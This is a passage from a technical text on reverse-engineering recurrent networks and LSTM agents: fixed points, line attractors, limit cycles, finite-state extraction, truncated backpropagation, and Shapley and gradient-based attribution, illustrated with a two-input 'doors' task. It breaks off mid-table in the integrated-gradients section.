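
### Fixed points

The forget gate alone doesn't determine how long a fact lasts, because the hidden state feeds back into the candidate and can renew what the gate removes. Take a cell with a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.05 and a fully open output gate, whose candidate depends only on the cell's own hidden state, with a weight of 5:

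```
c_t = 0.95 * c_(t-1) + 0.05 * tanh(5 * tanh(c_(t-1)))
```

If c is near 1, the forget gate removes about 0.05 at each step and the candidate adds almost exactly 0.05 back. The cell settles at 0.999 and stays there, although according to the retention table only 0.6 per cent should remain after 100 steps. By symmetry, it can also stay at −0.999.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged as long as the input stays constant. This cell has fixed points at −0.999, 0 and 0.999. *Linearization* approximates the update near a fixed point by its slope, the factor that multiplies a small disturbance at each step. Near ±0.999 the slope is 0.95, so disturbances die out. At 0 the slope is 1.2, so any disturbance grows until the cell reaches one of the other two points. The cell stores a bit by staying at one of the two stable points, and 0 is the border between them. A message that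 pushes the cell across 0 flips the bit, while a weaker push has no lasting effect.

For a whole network, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how each unit's current value affects each unit's next value. Its eigenvectors are patterns of activity, or modes, that evolve independently near the fixed point. Each mode grows or shrinks by a factor of λ, its eigenvalue, at each step, and its lifetime is 1/|ln|λ|| steps. In a single cell with constant gates and no feedback, λ is the forget gate's value, so the lifetime is the forgetting time above.

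Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a practical method:

1. Hold the input constant, usually at zero, and define a speed q that measures how fast the network's state is changing.
2. Starting from many states that the network visited during its task, adjust the state (not the weights) to make q smaller.
3. Collect the points where q is zero, which are fixed points, and those where it is very small, which are slow points.
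4. Linearize around each point and examine the eigenvalues.

Sussillo and Barak applied the search to a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three independent bits. A brief pulse on one of three inputs set the corresponding bit. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state in every direction except one. To see what the saddles did, they gradually increased the strength of one pulse from zero. The network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the next memory, so the saddle marked the border between the two memories, like the point at 0 in the single cell.

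Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses it received, which requires remembering two continuous quantities. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where the network's state drifted very little during a trial of about 30 seconds. A trained network needs to keep a fact only as long as the task requires, so a search for exact fixed points could miss its memory.

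### Line attractors

A cell with a forget gate of exactly 1 and a closed input gate can store any quantity, because every value is a fixed point. A *line attractor* is the same arrangement spread across a network, with a row of stable or nearly stable states. Disturbances away from the line fade, but a push along the line moves the state to a new position, where it stays.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for such lines in LSTMs and other recurrent networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words like "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The slowest mode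 lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. The network therefore kept a running balance of positive and negative words until the end of the review.

The line explains much but not all of this network's behaviour. At each step, the linearized update differed from the real one by about 10 per cent, and these errors accumulated, so a fully linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse. A running balance also ignores word order. On Yelp, the LSTM scored 95.05 per cent and a model that only counts words scored 93.37, which suggests that the LSTM also used some word order. On IMDB film reviews, the counting model did better, scoring 88.53 per cent to the LSTM's 86.93.

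*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found part of the missing mechanism in a GRU trained on an artificial version of the task, in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. This GRU also had a line attractor, but separate, short-lived modes carried the effect of these two words. A network can therefore keep a fact that matters for only a few steps outside its long-term store.

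A single balance cannot track the evidence for more than two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which N classes require a simplex of N − 1 dimensions. For three classes, the simplex is a triangle, and the state's position in it records the evidence for each class.

The state's position on a line attractor is a sum of evidence, and different histories can produce the same sum. If an agent keeps its evidence for door 1 this way, a clue on the board and a message from a peer can push the state equally far in the same direction. The line attractor then shows that the evidence survived the wait, but the state's position can't show whether the evidence came from the board or a peer.

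### Cycles and noise

A network can also remember through a state that keeps moving. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of states to which nearby states return. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had to hold back a response for a set delay. Their work included more than 35,000 trained networks. Among the small networks whose dynamics they could plot, some delayed the response by drifting past slow points and others by travelling around a limit cycle. Both kinds gave the right output during the trial, but afterwards the networks with limit cycles repeated the response, while the others settled down.

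Small changes in training affected which mechanism appeared. Larger learning rates made cycles more likely, and so did adding a 30-millisecond period after the response. One network first formed a line of slow points and later replaced it with a cycle. An agent that acts correctly after a delay could therefore be using either mechanism, and letting it run past the end of the task can help show which.

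The networks above had no environment that responded to them. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in mazes and in Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The agents used ungated recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba, a newer recurrent design, but not LSTMs. In the maze task, an agent saw only the three-by-three block around it on a ten-by-ten grid and played several episodes in the same maze. Reaching the goal returned it to the start but did not reset its memory, so it could learn a route in early episodes and repeat it later.

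Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced nearly the same loop in every episode. Li, Wu and colleagues analysed this as a limit cycle in the joint state, which combines the hidden state with the environment. The hidden state determines the agent's moves, the moves determine what it sees, and what it sees helps bring the hidden state back to the loop. After small disturbances, trained agents returned towards their original paths, while untrained networks diverged.

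Each episode begins at the same place, so the agent's observations repeat, but this repetition alone does not explain its loop. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this by starting a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states and feeding it the observations from one successful route over and over. Many of these runs settled into stable loops that produced the wrong moves. In a real maze, those moves would have led to different observations and broken the loop. Only some clusters of loops produced moves that would lead to the same observations again.

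They also tested whether the state on the cycle contained the route. Agents that started with an empty memory typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good path, while agents that started with a state copied from a settled cycle needed about 50. Agents still needed about 50 steps when the researchers kept only the dimensions most closely related to the shape of the path and randomized the rest. When the researchers randomized only the path-related dimensions, the number returned to about 250. In this maze task, the agents stored the route in a limited part of the hidden state.

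The finding may not extend to every game. Disturbed states took much longer to settle in Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or fish move independently of the agent. The maze and Procgen tasks also repeat by design, and Li, Wu and colleagues note that agents in tasks without episodes might use fixed points or other mechanisms.

Noise can also be part of the mechanism. A hidden Markov model is a random process that switches among hidden states, each of which produces output symbols with its own probabilities. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained ungated recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as such a process. Without input, every starting network state they tried settled to the same fixed point, though one might expect a separate stable point for each hidden state.

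With noise, the network moved around a closed orbit. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with a particular output, and jumped quickly between them. In a network of 150 units that imitated a two-state process, six "kick" neurons triggered the jumps, three for each direction. Two larger groups, totaling about 70 neurons, accumulated the noise until it pushed a kick neuron past its threshold. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the network stayed in its current region. When they doubled the neurons' activity, the network overshot the other region. Changing neurons outside this circuit did not stop the switching.

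The standard fixed-point search, which sets the input to zero, would have found one resting state here and missed the two regions. It suits the doors task better because the board is blank and the peer is silent during the wait. When an agent keeps receiving observations and messages, researchers have to supplement the search with runs on realistic input.

### Turning the memory into a table

A finite-state machine offers a more readable description. It has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation. In a Moore machine, each state also has an action attached. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from agents with GRUs:

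1. Record the hidden states and encoded observations while the trained agent plays.
2. Train two small networks to compress and reconstruct them through a bottleneck whose units can take only the values −1, 0 and 1.
3. Insert these bottlenecks into the agent and, if its play gets worse, train it further to match the original action probabilities.
4. Run the agent again and list every state, observation, next state and action that occurs.
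5. Merge states that lead to the same actions for every possible sequence of later observations, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

This worked well on artificial tasks with known answers, but the results depended on the size of the bottleneck. For one simple formal language, an 8-unit bottleneck gave a machine with 115 states and 96 per cent accuracy, while a 16-unit bottleneck gave one with four states and no errors.

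For the video game Pong, merging reduced about 380 states to three or four without lowering the perfect score of 21. In the three-state machine, each state stood for one action, and the next state depended only on the current screen, so the machine needed no memory of earlier screens. The machines for Bowling and Freeway followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

An extracted table describes the network only if the two behave alike. In Breakout, the original agent scored 773 but the extracted machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, the agent had to press a button to continue, and the machine failed to press it because the bottleneck reconstructed this rare situation badly. Even equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour, so a researcher should also compare the actions step by step on new episodes and note any combinations of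 state and observation that are missing from the table. This matters particularly for formal checks of safety or correctness, because a proof about an extracted controller applies to the original network only where the two agree. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same kind of bottleneck to extract controllers for verification.

Merging can also hide what the network stores. In the combining version of the doors task, a network that keeps both bits has four states during the wait. Two lead to door 0 and two to door 1, so merging leaves two states. A network that stores only the answer gives the same merged table. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) made a similar objection in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* after finding that merged states in Pong and Bowling covered screens that looked entirely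 different to a person.

They started from the unmerged machine instead and looked for decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. They then removed the branches at these points one at a time, sent the agent down the most common branch, and restored any branch whose removal lowered the score by more than a set tolerance. At one decision point in Pong, the agent followed one of three loops of moves depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Forcing the same loop every time did not change the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, and the resulting agents played from memory and ignored the screen.

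The Pong game was deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same screens. An agent could therefore play by using the screen without memory, as one machine does, or by keeping its place in a fixed sequence of moves without using the screen, as the other does. The two results are compatible for this reason, although they seem to contradict each other. This is the duplicate version of the doors task on a larger scale, and we can't tell from either machine which source the original network relied on.

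In Lunar Lander, where conditions vary at random, the same pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another, so observations mattered. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes produced mostly different states, and the tables became too large to interpret easily.

### Finding out which fact the state stands for

Each of these descriptions answers a different question about the receiver during its wait.

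| Description | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gate values | How quickly a cell's old content fades | Feedback that renews the content |
| Fixed and slow points | How many distinctions can last without new input | Memory that depends on continuing input |
| Cycles in the joint state | Memory that the agent's own actions help to maintain | Facts held outside the repeated behaviour |
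| Unmerged table | Which histories lead to different states | Differences too fine for the bottleneck, and rare situations |
| Merged table | Which distinctions can affect later actions | Stored facts that make no difference to the actions |

Finding stable points doesn't show which fact the network keeps. If a search finds two stable points during the wait, the network can store one bit by settling at one or the other, but that bit could be the board bit b, the message m or the answer. To find out which it is in the combining version, we can run all four combinations of b and m and record where the state ends up. If the endpoint changes only with b, the network has kept the board bit, and if it changes only with m, it has kept the message. If the state ends at one point when b and m match and at the other when they differ, the network has kept the answer.

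In the duplicate version, b and m always agree, so we can't tell from these runs whether the network stores b or m. We have to replace the peer's message with the opposite bit, which never happens in training, and see whether the state follows the board or the message.

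## How training decides what is kept

During an episode of the doors task, the receiver's LSTM keeps the board bit b in its state. The state resets when the episode ends, which erases b. The weights that made the network store b remain, and training adjusts them over many episodes.

Training produces such a memory only if storing the fact improves later reward or prediction, and if the error signal from that later step reaches the step where the fact arrived. In the combining version, the benefit is also hard to find gradually, because a network that knows only b still chooses correctly just 50 per cent of the time. Storing b doesn't help until the network also carries m and combines the two.

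### How the learning signal travels back

Researchers usually train recurrent networks by backpropagation through time. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) describes this as unfolding the network so that each time step becomes a layer. In the doors task it works as follows:

1. Run the network through the episode and store its states.
2. At the choice, compute how a small change in the cell state would change the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Here the loss depends on whether the chosen door earned a reward.
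3. Go back one step at a time, multiplying by the effect of each state on the next.
4. At every step, compute how the weights affected the state there. The sum over all steps is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight.

If the choice comes at step T, the weights that wrote b at step 1 receive this contribution:

```
(effect of c_T on loss) * (dc_T/dc_(T-1)) * ... * (dc_2/dc_1) * (effect of weights on c_1)
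```

Along the direct path through an LSTM cell, the learning signal is multiplied by the forget gate's value at each intermediate step, so it fades at the same rate as the stored content. The signal from a choice at step 81 is multiplied 80 times on its way back to step 1. If the forget gate is at 0.99, 45 per cent of the signal reaches step 1. At 0.95, 1.7 per cent does. In an untrained network with gates near 0.5, less than one part in 10^24 arrives. Because of this vanishing gradient problem, the network can learn to keep the gate open only if the gate is already nearly open. One remedy is to start the forget gate's bias at 3, which puts the gate at about 0.95.

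The training signal can also fade while the memory stays intact. The cell described above, with stable points at ±0.999, keeps a bit indefinitely, but its slope at those points is 0.95, so a small change to the stored value shrinks to 1.7 per cent of its original size after 80 steps. The gradient measures the effect of such small changes, so the stability that protects the bit from noise also weakens the signal that could train the network to store it.

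More training data only slowly extends the delays over which a gated recurrent network can learn. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines the learnability window as the longest delay at which the gradient signal still stands out from noise, given N training sequences. As a rough example, if the forget gate is 0.95 and averaging over N sequences reduces the noise by a factor of √N, four times as much data halves the noise and extends the window by only 13.5 steps. The window grows by a different law if the signal fades more slowly than exponentially. Its growth also depends on how often the noise takes extreme values, which make averaging less effective.

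### When the delay is longer than the training segment

Backpropagating through a long episode takes a lot of computation, so researchers normally cut episodes into segments and backpropagate within each one. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (Morad, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes this truncated method as standard in reinforcement learning and points out that the gradient across a segment boundary is always zero.

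Suppose the segments are 64 steps long, as in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, and the receiver chooses a door at step 81. The gradient from the reward can change how the network handles steps 65 to 81, but it doesn't reach step 1, where b appeared, or step 2, where m arrived, even if the forget gate is exactly 1. Morad and colleagues think a network is unlikely to learn dependencies longer than a segment, and in their experiments the truncated gradient was often a poor approximation of the full one.

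Conditioning experiments, like the doors task, have a cue, a gap, and an outcome to predict. *From Eye-blinks to State Construction* (2020) found that recurrent networks on such tasks were sensitive to the truncation length and needed a window comparable to the gap. Adding traces of earlier stimuli to the input made the networks less sensitive to truncation length. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, note that training fails to converge if the window is too short and converges slowly if it is too long. They propose choosing a tolerable error in the gradient and adjusting the window to meet it.

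A trained network can still remember for longer than its training window, because the same weights apply at every step. If some episodes have a delay of 20 steps, training can teach the network to store b and hold the forget gate open, and the open gate will still preserve b when the delay is 80 steps. Karpathy and colleagues' quotation-mark cell, which stayed on for longer than its training window, fits this explanation. If training carries the state forward from one segment to the next, a trace of b may also survive by chance, and training on the last segment can then teach the network to read it. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) builds in a slowly changing memory for this purpose and reports learning correlations well beyond the window.

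Real-time recurrent learning avoids truncation by carrying gradient information forward along with the state, though a signal that shrinks at every step still fades. Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024) explain in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* that the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the units multiplies the computation by 16. They made the method practical by restricting the connections between units, and their agents did as well as GRU agents or better on a range of control tasks.

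### Belief information during training

Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information about the ideal belief state an agent's hidden state contained as training went on. Their agents learned Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action, with later rewards discounted. They compared LSTMs, GRUs and three other gated designs on T-mazes with corridors of 50 and 100 steps, including a version in which the agent sometimes moved at random. In another task, Mountain Hike, the agent climbed towards a summit using only noisy altitude readings. A harder version also hid which way the agent was facing.

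Counting how often states and beliefs occur together is impractical for continuous vectors, so they trained a second network to estimate the mutual information:

1. At intervals during training, let the current agent play, and record its hidden state and the ideal belief at randomly chosen steps. Bayes' rule gives the exact belief in the T-mazes. In Mountain Hike, a set of sampled positions approximates it.
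2. Make a second set of pairs by shuffling, so that each hidden state goes with an unrelated belief.
3. Train the second network to give each pair a score that makes the right-hand side below as large as possible.

```
information >= average score of true pairs - log(average of exp(score) over shuffled pairs)
```

The estimate is a lower bound. In the 50-step maze, 51 positions and two possible treasure sides give 102 situations, so the maximum is 6.67 bits. The estimate for the best agents was about 6.5 bits.

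Return and belief information rose together in every task. Across all designs, their linear correlation was 0.82 in the 50-step maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other tasks. In the harder Mountain Hike, returns rose sharply as information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. Both quantities increase during training, so the correlation does not show that belief information improved play. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest training agents directly to increase this information, which would be a stronger test of causation.

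In the two mazes without random moves, no agent with less than about five bits in memory reached the maximum return, even though the best policy needs only one bit. The agent can see whether it is in the corridor or at the junction, so it only has to remember the cue that tells it which way to turn. The other bits concern its position in the corridor, which affects Q-values because the discounted reward ahead rises from about 1.5 at the start of the 50-step corridor to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues note that Q-values generally require a richer summary of the history than the best policy does. Position alone accounts for up to 5.67 bits, so a memory could hold more than five bits without containing the cue.

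To see what happens to useless information, they gave the agent noisy readings of one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. In GRU agents, information about the relevant variables rose during training and information about the useless ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agents had reached the best policy. But the useless information did not disappear, and with four such variables in the T-maze it still exceeded the relevant information. Another design, the bistable recurrent cell, did not shed useless information even with only one useless variable.

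The LSTM did poorly in several of these tasks, and the GRU struggled in the 100-step maze, but these are not fixed limits of the designs. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), every agent with a memory, including a GRU, solved a T-maze early in training, and Shchendrigin and colleagues' LSTMs succeeded on chains of T-mazes. The mazes and training methods differ between studies, so these results do not show why the networks had trouble in 2022.

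### What forms early and what forms late

Researchers can also save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and compare them. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) applies this method to a two-layer LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. Saphra and Lopez also trained other LSTMs, called taggers, to predict a property of the next word, such as its part of speech or the article it came from. After each of 50 passes through the data, they measured how similar the language model's activations were to each tagger's. SVCCA reduces both sets of activations to their main directions, then finds the weighted combinations that correlate best. Two language models with different random starts reached a similarity of only about 0.64, which served as a practical ceiling.

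The language model's similarity to the part-of-speech tagger was high early in training. Its similarity to the topic tagger was the lowest and the slowest to stabilize, and stayed below its similarity to a tagger trained on shuffled topic labels. Saphra and Lopez infer that the model at first discarded the wider context that identifies a topic, and later kept more of it. Part of speech improves next-word prediction immediately, while topic depends on words further back. The training sequences were 35 words long throughout, so a change in the window cannot explain why part of speech came first. Although the model's predictions improved a great deal over training, the results of ordinary probes hardly changed, possibly because these probes can succeed by memorising each word's usual tag.

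*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* studied agents with 512-unit GRUs. The agents had to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid, but saw only a 9-by-11 block of it at a time. Early in training, they mostly stayed near their starting point. After about 20,000 training iterations, or 1.3 billion steps, they began to travel farther, return to distant food patches and make tools more often. The researchers call the shift abrupt, although they logged data only every 2,048 iterations. Linear probes for position also became more accurate over training, but the early measurements are less certain because untrained agents died sooner and left less data. Plans in the Sokoban network, discussed below, also emerge over training.

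### Does training keep what the task needs?

The foraging agents learned to track their position through an auxiliary loss, an extra training target that required the network to output its position relative to its starting point at every step. When the researchers removed this loss, the position probes fell to chance, and performance dropped in large arenas but not in small ones. Reward alone did not lead the network to store its position, even though knowing it helped the agent. This weakens the paper's claim that planning-like behaviour arose "purely through emergent dynamics", at least for the position memory.

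The auxiliary loss probably helped because its learning signal had to pass back through fewer steps. Reward for returning to a food patch may come hundreds of steps after the agent first found it, well outside a 64-step segment. Position error is available at every step, and the network can reduce it by learning a one-step rule that adds the latest move to the previous position. By repeating that rule, the network keeps track of position for as long as the agent survives. Kuo and colleagues' prediction loss similarly brought a layer after the recurrent one closer to the ideal belief. An auxiliary loss on attention can also produce units that respond to other agents, as discussed in the comparison of physical and social information.

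Networks also keep information that their task does not require. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, GRUs learned to predict reward after an odour. Two units were enough for accurate predictions. Networks with 50 units predicted no better but held much more information about the full belief over 25 hidden states. A linear map from their activity explained 61 to 67 per cent of the variation in beliefs, compared with 38 to 41 per cent before training.

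Whether a network keeps information it doesn't need depends partly on the noise in its units and the penalty on their activity during training. Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, varied both while training ungated networks of 50 units on a task much like the combining version. A colour appeared, then a shape, and the correct answer was the XOR of the two. The shape's width was irrelevant. A linear probe could easily read the width from networks trained with little noise and a small penalty, but read it poorly from networks trained with moderate amounts of both, although they solved the task about equally well. Noise makes irrelevant activity more likely to interfere with the answer, and the penalty discourages all activity.

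The starting weights also mattered. When the input weights started large, probes could read every feature almost perfectly both before and after training. Stroud and colleagues took these measurements while the width was still visible, so the results describe what the state holds at that moment, not memory. They still show that networks can perform equally well while holding very different information. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys exposed to the same task, information about the width fell over learning, as it did in the networks with moderate noise and cost.

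Training also doesn't constrain what a network remembers in situations that never occur during training. In the odour experiment, some networks trained with no reward on 10 per cent of trials. When no reward followed an odour, their activity returned to its resting state soon after the last possible reward time. Networks that had always received a reward during training took longer to return, and the time varied more between them.

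In the duplicate version of the doors task, this freedom also applies to the choice between board and peer. Either bit is enough, so the receiver may learn to use whichever is easier to learn. Saphra and Lopez mention a related effect, gradient starvation, in which frequent and unambiguous features slow down the learning of others. Suppose the peer's copy of b arrives at step 70 instead of step 2, with segments still 64 steps long and the choice still at step 81. The learning signal from the choice reaches the message but not the board. Once the receiver always picks the right door from m, there is no error left to train it to keep b. The segment length would then have made it depend on its peer for a fact that its own board had shown.

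## Dividing a decision among its inputs

Suppose training has produced a receiver that always picks the right door. Attribution assigns each input a number for its share of the responsibility for one output, such as the choice of door 1. To calculate the board's share, we have to decide what the network would receive if the board bit b were missing, and methods differ on this. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, so researchers should state them with the result.

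### Shapley values for the two doors

A value function v(S) gives the result when only the inputs in the set S arrive. In the door example, v(S) is the proportion of correct choices. In the combining version, the receiver can only guess unless it has both bits. In the duplicate version, we first consider a receiver that uses whichever bit arrives.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the amount an input adds to the result, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. Two inputs have two possible orders:

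```
board's share = 1/2 * [v(b) - v(nothing)] + 1/2 * [v(both) - v(m)]
```

| Receiver | v(nothing) | v(b) | v(m) | v(both) | Board's share | Message's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Duplicate, uses either bit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Duplicate, ignores the board | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

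The first two receivers get identical shares, although they are opposites. Losing one bit reduces the first to guessing and makes no difference to the second. The last column separates them:

```
interaction = v(both) - v(b) - v(m) + v(nothing)
```

An interaction is called *synergy* when it is positive, meaning the inputs add more together than separately, and *redundancy* when it is negative, meaning they add less. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the shares hide this difference because the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the combining version, each bit adds nothing alone and receives half of +0.5. In the duplicate version, each bit adds 0.5 alone and receives half of −0.5, so its share is 0.25 in both versions. An attribution to board and peers should therefore include the interaction as well as the two shares.

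The third receiver faces the same task as the second but gets different shares, so we have to measure v by running the network. The shares also depend on what v measures. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Shapley values to the probability of an action, the expected return and the agent's own prediction of its return. A message that confirms an agent's plan might raise the predicted return without changing the action.

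### Synergy and redundancy in bits

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two inputs carry about a target into four parts, none of them negative. As *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) sets out, each input has some unique information, both share the redundant part, and the synergistic part is available only from the two together. For the right door, the parts satisfy:

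```
I(b ; door)    = unique to b + redundancy
I(m ; door)    = unique to m + redundancy
I(b, m ; door) = unique to b + unique to m + redundancy + synergy
```

In the combining version, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1, so the whole bit is synergy. In the duplicate version, they are all 1, so the whole bit is redundancy.

Most cases are less clear, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a common solution is to set the redundancy equal to the smaller of the first two quantities. This can give odd results. If b and m are independent and there are four doors, one for each combination, each bit supplies a different half of the answer, but under this rule, one bit of information counts as redundant and the other as synergistic. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*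 (2026) reviews the competing measures. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) points out that the decomposition could start just as well from a definition of synergy as from one of redundancy.

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives synergy minus redundancy, which needs no extra definition. It is +1 for the combining version and −1 for the duplicate version. Because it is a net value, it would be zero if a receiver had to solve one task of each kind at once, even though both effects were present. The interaction term above has the same weakness.

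A decomposition of recorded behaviour also cannot show which input a receiver uses when its inputs always match. In the duplicate version, b always equals m, so b predicts the choice perfectly even if the receiver ignores its board. The recorded choices would show one bit of redundancy whether or not the receiver uses its board. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) applies the same division to the effects of interventions, which could distinguish the two cases.

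### What replaces a missing input

A network with a fixed number of inputs can't run without one of them, so researchers replace the one they want to remove with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list common choices: zeros, the average input, random examples from the training data, and altered versions of the input such as a blurred image.

Whether a baseline represents absence depends on how the input is coded. In the doors task, a baseline of zero looks like the blank board that the receiver gets at other steps if bits are coded as +1 and −1, but it is a real board bit if they are coded as 0 and 1. In the foraging game with four symbols, an average message would be a mixture of all four, which no partner ever sends.

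A serious objection is that the network may not have been trained on such inputs, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) make this point in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* about blurred and masked game screens, which the game could not have produced.

One way to avoid impossible inputs is to fill in missing features with realistic values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) averages the agent's policy over the values that the missing features could have, given the features that are present. But this can credit an input that the network ignores. For example, if we know b and have to fill in m for the duplicate receiver that uses only m, the realistic value is m = b, so the receiver picks the right door. This raises v(b) from 0.5 to 1 and the board's share from 0 to 0.25.

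Filling in m with a coin flip correctly gives the board a share of zero, but half of the resulting episodes contain contradictory bits, which never occur in training. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent. The inputs are not independent when agents look at overlapping parts of a board. The coin flip is better for finding out what a particular network uses, because the realistic value carries information from the board into the message.

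The objection is weaker when an input is sometimes missing in normal play. IC3Net agents, for example, can stay silent, so a receiver trained with them has already learned to act without a message.

### Shapley values over time steps

In a recurrent network, replacing an early input also changes the memory at every later step. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, consider three ways to handle this:

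1. Keep the hidden state fixed and replace only the current input. At the doors, both bits have already passed, so neither gets any credit.
2. Treat the hidden state as one more input. It then gets the credit for both bits, with no division between them.
3. Replace inputs anywhere in the sequence and run the network again from the start. This can credit b and m separately, and it is the method that Bento and colleagues adopt.

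TimeSHAP gives each event a switch z, which is 1 if the event stays and 0 if an average from the training data replaces it:

```
new event t = z_t * (actual event t) + (1 - z_t) * (average event)
```

It runs the network with many settings of the switches and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The model's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

A sequence of l events has 2^l subsets, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical as sequences get longer. TimeSHAP looks for a point before which the events together have little effect, and treats those events as a single input. When Bento and colleagues applied it to a GRU that detected bank account takeovers, this grouping could cut sequences to about a tenth of their length. The latest event accounted for only 41 per cent of the score on average, so an explanation based on the current input alone would have missed more than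 half. TimeSHAP also gave a high share to the client's age, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often.

TimeSHAP keeps the later observations as recorded, although an agent that had seen something different at step 1 might have moved differently and then seen a different board at step 2. Its shares therefore describe how the network processes the recorded sequence, not what would have happened in the game.

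### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency takes much less computation. It measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly and the others stayed the same. It uses no baseline, but it describes only small changes around the actual input.

For early inputs to an LSTM, this measure tends to fade. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that when the terms that pass through the recurrent weights die out, the effect of one hidden state on the next is approximately

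```
o_t * (1 - tanh(c_t)^2) * f_t
```

The saliency of an input from n steps earlier contains n such factors, so it fades in the same way as the training signal. In both cases, the gradient can fade while the fact stays in memory, as in the self-renewing cell with stable points at ±0.999.

Ismail and colleagues tested this on sequences of 100 steps in which only one block of inputs determined the class. When the block came in the middle, between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of sequences correctly, but its saliency map had an overlap of 0.000 with the important inputs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the block came in the first 30 steps, accuracy was only 53.4 per cent. The LSTM had not learned to use the block in that case, so its empty saliency map is not evidence against saliency.

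Stronger evidence came from brain scans taken while people performed a task and then rested. The network had to identify the task from the scans. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information. Yet more than 70 per cent of the inputs that the LSTM's map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent.

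Ismail and colleagues also built a modified LSTM that at each step takes a learned mixture of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a shorter path to early inputs. Removing the inputs that the modified network's map marked as important lowered the original LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent. The original LSTM had therefore relied on inputs that its own map had not marked as important. The modification is useful when training a new network, but it can't be used to explain an existing LSTM.

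Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x' to the actual input x:

```
share of input i = (x_i - x'_i) * average slope of f with respect to x_i along the line
```

The shares always add up to f(x) − f(x'). For the self-renewing cell, the line from a blank board to the actual bit passes through the region near 0 where small changes matter, so the method can detect an effect that the gradient at the actual input misses.

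The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose a receiver in the combining version computes the score −b × m, with bits coded as +1 and −1, and chooses door 1 when the score is positive. In an episode with b = 1 and m = −1, the score is 1.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Board's share | Message's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blank (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
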